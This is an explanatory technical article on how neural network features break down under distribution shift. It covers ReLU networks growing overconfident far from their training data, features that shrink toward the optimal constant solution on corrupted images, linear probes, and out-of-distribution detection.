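# How a neural network's learned features break down when its inputs change sharply

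## What a learned feature is and how its breakdown is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network turns an input, such as a photograph, into successive lists of numbers and then into an answer. Those lists encode the network's learned features, which are properties of the input that helped it get the training examples right. These features tend to work well on inputs that resemble the training data, but they can fail in several ways on inputs that don't. The failures are hard to tell apart from the network's answers alone, yet they need different repairs.

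### From pixels to an answer

The running example here is ResNet-50, an image classifier, which is a network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. It is usually trained on images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection whose 1,000 classes range from dog breeds to kitchen tools. A picture enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network then applies a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, often replacing negative results with zero. The resulting numbers are activations, and the full list of them for one input at one layer is that layer's representation of the input.

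By the end of the chain, ResNet-50 has 2,048 small grids of activations, and it averages each grid to a single number. The resulting list of 2,048 numbers is the photograph's representation, h, which can also be treated as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. The last layer, called the readout, has a weight vector w and a bias b for each class and computes that class's score as w · h + b. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Because the readout uses only h, two pictures that produce the same h get the same prediction, even if they show different things.

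A feature is a unit or a direction in a representation that tracks some property of the input. If one of the 2,048 numbers is large for pictures with fur and near zero otherwise, that unit is a fur feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes how a single unit often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to people. This is one reason researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector v, and the product v · h rises and falls with the property. When people can name the property, v is a concept direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which worked with image classifiers, reports that a concept can be specified after training with just a set of example images. One simple way to get a direction for stripes is to subtract the average representation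 of plain objects from the average representation of striped ones.

Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four senses: single neurons, linear directions, the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and the components of a circuit. Barez and colleagues require that a feature track a property and also that changing the feature change the network's behaviour. They caution that some properties do not lie along a linear direction, and that a direction researchers have found may be only one of several internal encodings of the same property. Losing that direction therefore does not prove that the network has lost the property.

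### How inputs can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it now receives. In each of the three standard kinds, one part of the joint distribution of the input x and its correct label y stays fixed.

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(x) change, while the rule P(y | x) that links an input to its label stays the same. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night.
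- Label shift: the proportions of the classes P(y) change, while the inputs within each class P(x | y) do not. A classifier might meet far more cats than its training set held.
- Concept shift: the inputs stay the same and the right answers change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) takes its example from newspapers, where the location of the paper determines whether an article counts as local or world news.

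A frozen network, one whose weights no longer change, always computes the same representation from the same picture. Concept shift therefore changes the correct answers but not the features. Pure label shift changes the average representation over many pictures, but each picture is still of a familiar kind. The features themselves can break down only when pictures are of an unfamiliar kind, either because of covariate shift or because they show objects from outside the training classes.

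In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) contrast a dog in a raincoat against a dark background with a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats. "Dog" is still one of the available labels, and good enough features would let the classifier choose it. The same is true of corrupted pictures of familiar objects, including those in ImageNet-C, a benchmark that adds noise, blur, fog and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. With the fox, every output is wrong however good the features are, so the useful test is whether the features separate pictures of foxes from pictures of dogs. Terminology differs between papers. Tamang and colleagues classify new classes as "concept" or "semantic" shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* classifies them as label shift.

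To make an adversarial input, an attacker uses the network's weights to compute a change to the picture, often too slight for a person to notice, that pushes the answer towards an error. Because this change is tailored to the weights and fog is not, a finding about fog may well not hold for attacks.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data, and inputs can be OOD to different degrees. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measure this degree for whole datasets. They train a simple classifier to tell training inputs from new ones, then average the probability of "new" that it assigns to the new ones. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means perfect separation. Kang and colleagues point out a flaw in the score. A test set with only one kind of training picture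 scores high because it is easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network probably handles it well.

### The comparison with sensory overload

The breakdown of a network's learned features partly resembles sensory overload in people. *Sensory processing sensitivity and overstimulation in daily life* defines sensory overload as excessive or atypical stimulation that exceeds a person's usual thresholds, though *A neuropsychological perspective on sensory hypersensitivity after acquired brain injury*, a review, found many overlapping terms with no standard meaning. The word "atypical" fits networks well, because a system that copes with its ordinary range of input can process input outside that range badly, even when the input contains everything needed for a correct answer.

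Sharply changed inputs usually cause trouble because they are unfamiliar, not because they are excessive. ResNet-50 receives 150,528 numbers whether the picture shows a dog or television static, and a photograph taken at night contains less light than the network's training pictures. Overlong text is an exception, because it gives a language model more to process.

Fatigue has no counterpart either. Tiredness and low mood make people more prone to overstimulation, but a network with fixed weights represents a foggy picture the same way whether it is the first or the thousandth it has processed. A network that keeps learning while in use can get worse over time, but through changes to its weights. An overloaded person also finds the stimuli aversive, and shrunken or lopsided activations are not evidence that a network experiences anything similar.

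### Norm, concentration and rank

The feature norm is the length of a representation vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It measures how strong a signal reaches the next step. In the readout's formula w · h + b, when h is very short, w · h is close to zero and the answer is determined by the bias b, which is the same for every picture.

Concentration, or sparsity, is the share of the squared length that the few largest coordinates carry. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, a study of language models, use a version that they call Top-k Energy:

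Top-k Energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

With k at 10, a vector whose coordinates are all equal in size scores about 10%, and a vector with one non-zero coordinate scores 100%. They also report Hoyer sparsity, which compares the sum of the absolute values with the norm and ranges from 0 for the first vector to 1 for the second. Three small vectors show how norm and concentration can vary independently.

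| Representation | Feature norm | Share of squared length in the largest coordinate | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6.0 | 25% | 0 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1) | 5.3 | 89% | 0.49 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.53 | 89% | 0.49 |

The first two vectors have similar norms, 6.0 and 5.3, so the norm alone barely distinguishes them. But the largest coordinate accounts for 9/36 of the squared norm in the first and 25/28 in the second. The third vector is the second scaled to a tenth of its size, so it has a much smaller norm but the same concentration.

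Norm and concentration are both hard to interpret on their own. Norms are comparable only within one network and one layer, and a shift in the inputs can raise or lower them. In one network that estimates age from faces, Kang and colleagues found that the norm at an inner layer fell when they blurred the pictures and rose when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Concentration depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the space can turn (3, 3, 3, 3) into (6, 0, 0, 0) without changing the vector's length or losing information, and a readout rotated to match would give the same answers. The axes are meaningful where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. But Barez and colleagues explain that no operation singles out the axes in a language model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. High concentration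 is therefore harder to interpret there.

Feature rank is a property of a collection of inputs, not of a single vector. To measure it, researchers put the representations of many pictures into a table, one row per picture, and count how many independent directions the rows occupy. Small variations in real activations would nearly always make a strict count high, so in practice researchers count the directions needed to account for almost all of the total, such as 99%. Suppose that four pictures give (3, 3, 3, 3), (6, 6, 6, 6), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2). Each vector is perfectly even, but all four lie on one line, so the rank is 1. If four other pictures give (5, 0, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5), each vector is completely concentrated in one entry and the rank is 4. A low rank limits how many distinctions any linear readout can draw, but high concentration in each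 vector does not by itself impose that limit.

Jin and colleagues report an "Effective Rank", a name that can also cause confusion because the quantity is another measure of concentration within a single vector. They compute it from the entropy of the vector's squared coordinates, and it is 1 for (3, 3, 3, 3) and about 0.40 for (5, 1, 1, 1). A fall in it does not show that representations across many inputs have lost dimensions.

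### Linear probes

Norm, rank and concentration describe the shape of representations but not their content, which researchers can test with a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect representations from one layer for many labelled inputs, and fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the representation. The probe's accuracy on held-out inputs shows how well a linear rule can predict the label from that layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model, because they measure the model without influencing it.

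On ResNet-50, probes misclassified 99% of validation pictures at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later probes received more numbers as input (2,048 against 256), which may explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks where that number stayed the same.

Alain and Bengio explain this result by saying that the layers rearrange information about the input into a form that a linear rule can use. The layers cannot add information, because the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that no layer can recover what earlier layers lost. The pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the dog as the last layer does, but in a form that a linear rule cannot use. A linear probe measures only the information that a linear rule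 can use, so a layer may still contain information about a property that the probe cannot find.

A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio's probes cut the error from 8% to 2% in a small handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which researchers give the inputs random labels, fit the probe again, and subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. A small difference means that the probe's own flexibility may explain its success. They also stress that a probe can detect a property that later layers never use.

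### Gone, or present and misread

These instruments can test whether a failure under shift occurs because the representation has lost the information or because the readout misclassifies a representation that still contains it. A drop in accuracy can't distinguish these cases, as a simple example shows. Suppose a network represents clear pictures of dogs as (4, 1) and of cats as (1, 4), and its readout outputs "dog" when the first number is above 2. It classifies every clear picture correctly. Now suppose the pictures are foggy, and half of them show dogs.

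In one case, every foggy picture becomes (1, 1). The readout always answers "cat" and is right half the time. No other readout could do better, because the representation no longer distinguishes the animals. In the other case, foggy dogs become (1.5, 0.5) and foggy cats become (0.5, 1.5). The readout still always answers "cat" and scores 50%, but lowering its threshold from 2 to 1 would separate the animals perfectly. The two networks have the same accuracy, even though the first needs better features and the second needs only a different threshold.

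Researchers can use a probe to distinguish information that is misread from information that is lost. They first fit the probe on clear pictures and test it on foggy ones to see whether the original readout still works. If it fails, they fit a new probe on labelled foggy pictures and test it on other foggy pictures. If the new probe succeeds, the information has survived but has moved or shrunk. If the original probe scores 95% on clear pictures and 50% in fog, and the new one reaches 75% in fog, misreading explains part of the loss, and the rest is information that a linear rule, at least, could not recover.

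That misreading may be common. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) challenges the usual explanation that deep networks fail out of distribution because they never learned the right features. Its experiment suggests that ordinary training already learns sufficient features and that the final predictor is the bottleneck. If so, retraining only the last linear layer on a little data from the new setting should work very well. However, this retraining requires labelled examples of the new inputs, which a deployed system often doesn't have when it needs them.

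In a parallel case from language models, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B that classified unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The paper concludes that a wrong answer from the model does not always mean that the model was unable to determine the truth. The probe's accuracy is evidence that the information is present, but it does not show whether the model was using it. To check this more directly, Barez and colleagues describe removing the probe's direction from the representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the direction probably mattered, though an imperfect removal can damage neighbouring features and produce the same effect. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

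## A small network far from its data: activations that grow without limit

In many simple networks, the features of an input far from the training data grow in proportion to the input. The readout converts larger features into larger gaps between the class scores, so a classifier can become more confident as its inputs become less like the training data. This happens because of the nonlinear function these networks apply between layers, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show it.

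### Regions with one formula each

The most common nonlinear rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, and a chain of such steps reduces to a single affine map, f(x) = Wx + b. When the input crosses a point where a unit switches, W and b change. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and computes one affine map in each.

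Take a network with a single input x, hidden units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), and two classes, A and B. The score for A is 0.5h₁ and the score for B is h₂.

| Input | Representation (h₁, h₂) | Score for A minus score for B |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | (0, 1 − x) | x − 1 |
| x from 0 to 1 | (x, 1 − x) | 1.5x − 1 |
| x above 1 | (x, 0) | 0.5x |

Unlike the middle region, the two outer regions extend without limit. Suppose every training input lay between −2 and 2. The training data would then include no evidence about x = 20, but the network would still apply the same formula there as at x = 2, because both inputs fall in the same region.

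Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference in the last column. At x = 2 the gap is 1 and the network gives A a probability of 73%. At x = 20 the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%.

Between those two inputs, the representation changes from (2, 0) to (20, 0). Its norm grows tenfold, but its direction and concentration stay the same. It also retains all the information about the input, since the first coordinate still equals x. The fault is in the readout, which converts norm into confidence at the same rate however far the input is from the training data.

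### Why confidence approaches 100%

Larger networks behave the same way, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units and the usual kinds of pooling. Most standard image classifiers of the time were networks of this kind.

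The proof takes any input x and multiplies it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. There are finitely many regions, so the line must reach a last one and stay there. In that region the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of weights in the affine map. The score of the class with the largest v_k · x eventually exceeds all the others by an amount that grows with α, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

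The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in any region, because the gap between their outputs would stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The result holds for "almost any" x because in a few exceptional directions two classes tie for the fastest growth.

They also tested how far away an input has to be to get a high-confidence prediction. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits (MNIST), one on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and two on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They then multiplied every pixel in images of random noise by α and searched for the smallest α that produced 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

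Most of these scaled images could not exist as pictures, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. If every input value lies between 0 and 1, every activation in a frozen network also has a maximum, and the theorem does not directly apply. It is mainly relevant to inputs without a fixed ceiling, such as some physical or medical measurements. It also poorly predicts what happens with ordinary unfamiliar photographs, on which Kang and colleagues found that features tend to shrink. Even when Hein and colleagues forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, each of the four classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

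### When the straight continuation is correct

The theorem describes what happens eventually, but *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that a ReLU network's predictions follow straight lines almost as soon as its inputs leave the training range. The paper studied regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. It proved that the network's slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an idealised network with two layers, unlimited width and very small training steps. In experiments with real networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

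Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true function is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear function everywhere if it has enough training data and the data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input dimension constant during training, or allowed some dimensions only one sign, errors outside the training range were much larger even though the target was linear. They suggest that spurious correlations do similar damage, because they leave some combinations of features out of the training data. For example, a collection of photographs might show camels only in deserts.

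More data from the same range does not help the networks extrapolate curved functions. They failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has corners but follows a straight line in every direction from the origin.

### Measurements with three kinds of unit

The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover the units smoother than ReLU that many current networks use. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of unit. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3, then tested them between −6 and 6. All three networks fitted the training range almost exactly but departed from the parabola outside it.

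Beyond its training data, the ReLU network continued in a straight line at its last slope. Since x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3, the expected line is roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases. The outputs of sigmoid units are bounded in both directions. As the units reached their limits one by one, the sigmoid network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

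The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A GELU unit with a positive input weight grows to the right and goes to zero on the left, and a unit with a negative weight does the reverse. Fitting a symmetrical curve such as x² normally takes some of each. The trained network had 34 positive and 30 negative units, so its output grew on both sides, with final slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, but the correct answer at both points is 40,000.

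Rocha and colleagues repeated the test with networks of between 4 and 128 units. Of 15 networks, 14 diverged on both sides. The remaining network fitted the training data poorly. Training had left all its input weights positive, and its output settled at a constant on the left. Close to the training data, between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed the parabola better than the other two, so its growth is a problem mainly farther out.

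They also describe a case where extrapolation works. A ReLU network that learns |x| from an interval containing the corner at zero has essentially no error at any distance, because |x| consists of two straight pieces and the training data includes part of each. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight pieces, but training data that covers only three teeth doesn't show where the others turn.

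Rocha and colleagues use this and much other material to argue far more broadly that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes a representation structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The measurements on x² and |x| are consistent with that view but give it limited support, since they come from one-layer networks with a single input. Rocha and colleagues confine even their narrower claim about divergence to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, partly to reconcile it with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues report.

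### Attempts to lower the confidence

Temperature scaling, a standard way to reduce a classifier's overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. The classifier still becomes overconfident, but only at inputs farther from the data. With a constant of 10, the two-unit network above reaches 99.995% confidence at x = 200 instead of x = 20.

Hein and colleagues instead changed the training, using a method called ACET. It adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the variant that produces the highest confidence, and penalises that confidence. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average confidence on such worst-case noise from 100% to 11%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, whose pictures are more like CIFAR-10's, it stayed at 76%. The theorem still holds for these networks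 because they consist of ReLU units. The median scaling factor for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and did not change on CIFAR-100.

A Bayesian readout replaces each weight with a range of plausible values and averages the predictions over that range. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved that doing this for the last layer alone keeps the confidence of a two-class network below a fixed ceiling. As the features grow, the average score gap and the spread of plausible gaps grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them levels off. If the weight 0.5 in the two-unit network becomes a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the paper's approximate formula gives a confidence of 70% at x = 2 and a ceiling of about 83%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the ceiling is 99.97%, which is too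 high to give much warning. A wider range of weights lowers the ceiling but also makes the network less confident about familiar inputs.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses this by adding a source of uncertainty that is negligible near the training data but whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from it. Far from the data, the spread in the class scores outgrows the average gap between them, so the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes.

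Monitoring a network's uncertainty does not solve this problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) analysed several common uncertainty scores, including the highest class probability and the disagreement between separately trained networks. They proved that, under mild conditions, these scores converge to a fixed level as one input value grows without limit. An alarm set to go off only above that level will not go off, however extreme the input becomes.

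Modelling where the training data lie gives more reliable warnings. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) fitted one density model to the training images and another to a large collection of other images. Their classifier gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes where the second density is much higher than the first, and it provably approaches equal probabilities far from the data. The method needs a suitable collection of other images. It also changes only the confidence, so the top class stays the same even when it is wrong.

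A density model can also use the growth of the features directly, as a warning sign that an input is far from the training data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem about models that estimate the density of a ReLU network's features. As an input moves outwards, its features move away from those of the training data, and the estimated density tends to zero. The theorem requires the rows of the outermost affine maps to be linearly independent, which is impossible if the network has more features than input values.

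Layer normalisation can also stop the growth inside the network. It subtracts the mean of a representation's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by their standard deviation. In the two-unit network it would turn both (2, 0) and (20, 0) into (1, −1), so the readout would give the same output for both. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded for every input. They also showed that some weight settings fit the training data equally well but still give unbounded outputs, so the result depends on how training proceeds.

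In their tests on small networks, the outputs of the versions with layer normalisation levelled off soon after the inputs left the training range, while the plain ReLU network's outputs continued their last trend. Continuing the trend is correct for one of the functions they tested, a straight line. Layer normalisation prevents extreme outputs there but makes the network less accurate, because it discards the overall size of the representation, which the network needs to extrapolate the line.

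## Image classifiers on rotated and noisy pictures: features that shrink

Rotation or noise can make a photograph unrecognisable without pushing its pixel values far outside the ordinary range. A classifier's features usually shrink on such pictures, whereas they grow when an input grows without limit. Kang and colleagues found that as the features shrink, the network's outputs converge on roughly the same answer for every picture, close to the best answer the network could give without seeing a picture.

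### The best answer without an input

A network's training loss is a measure of how wrong its outputs are, averaged over the training examples. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the single output f that would make this average as small as possible if the network had to give it for every input:

OCS = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct label of training example i, and N is the number of examples. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the OCS depends only on the loss and the training labels. Kang and colleagues calculated the OCS for three common losses.

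| Loss | What the network outputs | OCS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Mean squared error | A number | The average training label |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean μ and a variance σ² | The mean and variance of the training labels |

Cross-entropy penalises a low probability for the correct class. The Gaussian loss is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², which penalises both large errors and unnecessarily wide estimates. If all the labels share one μ and one σ², the Gaussian loss is lowest when μ is the average label and σ² is the average squared distance from it.

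For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the OCS gives each class 10%, the most cautious answer possible. But if 95% of a classifier's training scans were healthy, its OCS is 95% "healthy", and reverting to it on an unreadable scan would produce a confident and possibly dangerous answer. A network trained with squared error cannot express uncertainty, so one that estimates age would output the average age. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than unlimited growth, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

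### Outputs under a growing shift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on inputs that differed from its training data.

- They tested classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-10) on corrupted versions, and ImageNet classifiers on sketches and artistic renditions.
- They trained a classifier of furniture and other household objects on product pictures and tested it on clip art, artworks and ordinary photographs.
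- Two datasets kept the same classes but changed the subclasses within them.
- The remaining datasets contained skin lesions from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users.

All the image networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The network for reviews was DistilBERT, a small transformer, the kind of network used in current language models.

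They measured the shift with the OOD score, which shows how easily a simple classifier can tell test inputs from training inputs. For pictures, this classifier was linear and used representations from a separately trained ResNet-18. They then measured the distance between the network's outputs and the OCS, using the average squared difference for squared-error models and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the other two losses. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

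For all three losses and for both artificial and natural shifts, the outputs moved closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose. With cross-entropy, for example, the average prediction for pictures of the digit 6 spread more evenly across the classes as the digits rotated further, and the prediction for cars did the same as noise increased.

As the shift grew, the networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted higher variance, closer to the high variance of the training labels. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the outputs just shrink towards zero, which would also flatten class probabilities.

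The evidence is much weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks. Kang and colleagues kept only the new Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift in the data larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the OCS.

The distance measure also requires the training and test sets to have similar mixes of labels. Suppose one class makes up 60% of the training labels and another 10%. A fully confident answer has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the OCS if it names the common class and 2.30 if it names the rare one. A test set with more of the common class would therefore seem to show reversion even if the features had not changed.

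### How the signal fades

A layer with weight matrix W multiplies an incoming representation φ by W, then adds its biases. Kang and colleagues found that training tends to make W amplify a few directions strongly, and that the representations of training pictures lie mostly along those directions. The representation of an unfamiliar picture lies more in directions that W amplifies less, so Wφ is shorter. This can happen again at later layers, until the signal from the picture is weak compared with the biases.

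For example, the matrix W = diag(1, 0.1) leaves the first coordinate of a representation unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1. If a familiar picture has the representation (3, 0.5), W changes it to (3, 0.05), and its norm stays at about 3.0. If an unfamiliar picture has the representation (0.5, 3), which has the same initial norm, W changes it to (0.5, 0.3), and its norm falls to 0.58.

We can now add a readout for two classes, A and B, where A makes up 60% of the training labels. The score gap in favour of A is the first coordinate plus a bias of 0.405, and the bias alone gives A a probability of 60%. The network then gives A a probability of 97% for the familiar picture and 71% for the unfamiliar one. If the first coordinate fell to zero, the probability would be 60%, which is the OCS.

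Applying the same layer again would barely shrink the signal further. A second multiplication by W turns (0.5, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.03), which lies almost entirely in the amplified direction. For a signal to keep fading through a deep network, later layers must shrink part of what earlier layers preserve.

Kang and colleagues found that this happens in real networks. They measured the average squared length of Wφ in a four-layer network on rotated digits and in a ResNet-20 on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, and divided each average by its value for ordinary pictures. In the later layers, this ratio fell steadily as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more in deeper layers.

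They also measured what share of a representation's squared length lay in the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most. In the example above, this share is 97% for (3, 0.5) and 3% for (0.5, 3). In the trained networks, it fell as the shift grew.

Setting the signal entering one of the final layers to zero shows what the biases produce on their own. The output was close to the OCS, both for a network trained with cross-entropy and for one trained with squared error. The explanation needs this result because shrinking features alone would make outputs similar to one another but would not make them resemble the training labels.

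The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Layer normalisation gives every representation a similar length, but shrinkage can still occur when W multiplies the representations. For example, (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 3) have the same length, and the difference arises only after that multiplication.

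*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a related account that describes each input by its gradient instead of its activations. The gradient records how the network's output would respond to a small change in each weight. In experiments on digits, accuracy fell as the test inputs' gradients became less similar to those of the training data. This supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs depend on directions that training did not cover, but it does not test whether the activations shrink.

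### What the theorem proves

Kang and colleagues proved part of this account for an idealised network with L layers of ReLU units, no biases, and a single output f(x) whose sign determines which of two classes is predicted. Each input vector has length at most 1. The network is trained by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The proof also assumes that training reaches the smallest weights for which the output on every training example has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

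Under these conditions, a network much deeper and wider than its task requires ends up with weight matrices close to rank one. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction and maps any input perpendicular to it to zero. In the limit, W in the example would be diag(1, 0).

Kang and colleagues proved that the features of training inputs must stay long. A network fits its data with margin γ if every training output has the right sign and a size of at least γ. When it does, and there are enough examples, the average feature norm at each layer is at least roughly proportional to γ. Short features could not produce outputs of that size because the weights in later layers have limited strength.

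For shifted inputs, each layer has one favoured direction. If the part of the representation along that direction averages at most ε at any one layer, the average size of the final output is at most about

C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where C₀ and C₂ are constants. The second term approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so this inequality alone does not force the output towards zero. The proof contains a tighter expression, with 1 subtracted under the square root, that does approach zero with depth. The claim that the signal collapses relies on that tighter expression.

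The theorem also assumes that a shifted input misses the favoured direction, and does not prove that rotated or noisy pictures do. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that these pictures miss it because training never optimises the network for such inputs, and their measurements on trained networks support this hypothesis.

In networks with one bias added at the output, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples that the network classifies by the smallest margin. If those examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set, the bias approximates the OCS. If most of them belong to the rarer class, the bias favours that class instead.

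### Directions the network ignores

A matrix's null space is the set of directions it maps to zero. *SING* (2026), a tool for analysing classifiers, defines the null space of a whole classifier as the directions in feature space that don't change the class scores. ResNet-50's readout has 1,000 class vectors in a 2,048-dimensional feature space, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. Information about colour, texture and background can lie there.

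In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) found that pictures from a new domain can lie in the null space of the features a network learned from its training data, and linked this to failures under shift. They showed this with rotated digits, wildlife photographs, artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and two collections that show the same kinds of object in different styles.

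They then projected the network's internal representations onto the directions that gave the best accuracy on the training data, which removes everything outside those directions. This consistently improved accuracy in the new domains. The improvement suggests that fading is not the whole problem, since the removed part must still have been affecting the answers, possibly because training never had to correct the weights along directions that the training pictures did not use.

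Directions that have little effect on the network's answer can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) split each representation into a part that contributes most to the class scores and a part that contributes least. The part that contributes least separated inputs very different from the training data from familiar ones better than the full activations did. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, in which an unfamiliar picture still produces activity, but in directions that barely affect the answer.

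Such a detector needs a network that preserves the neglected directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied networks trained on data from a single domain, such as a classifier trained only on chest X-rays. Training can suppress the directions that would reveal a change of domain, so the representations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs both lie almost entirely within the directions that separate the classes. If the two are also similar within those directions, neither class scores nor distances between representations will distinguish them. The paper presents its mathematical bounds as a way to diagnose this failure and does not claim they are tight.

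### Inputs that keep or raise the norm

Adversarial pictures make features grow instead of shrink. Kang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The attacked digits had a higher out-of-distribution (OOD) score than the originals, but their representations were longer at every layer and their outputs were farther from the optimal constant solution (OCS). This is probably because the attack pushes the representation towards directions that the network's weights amplify.

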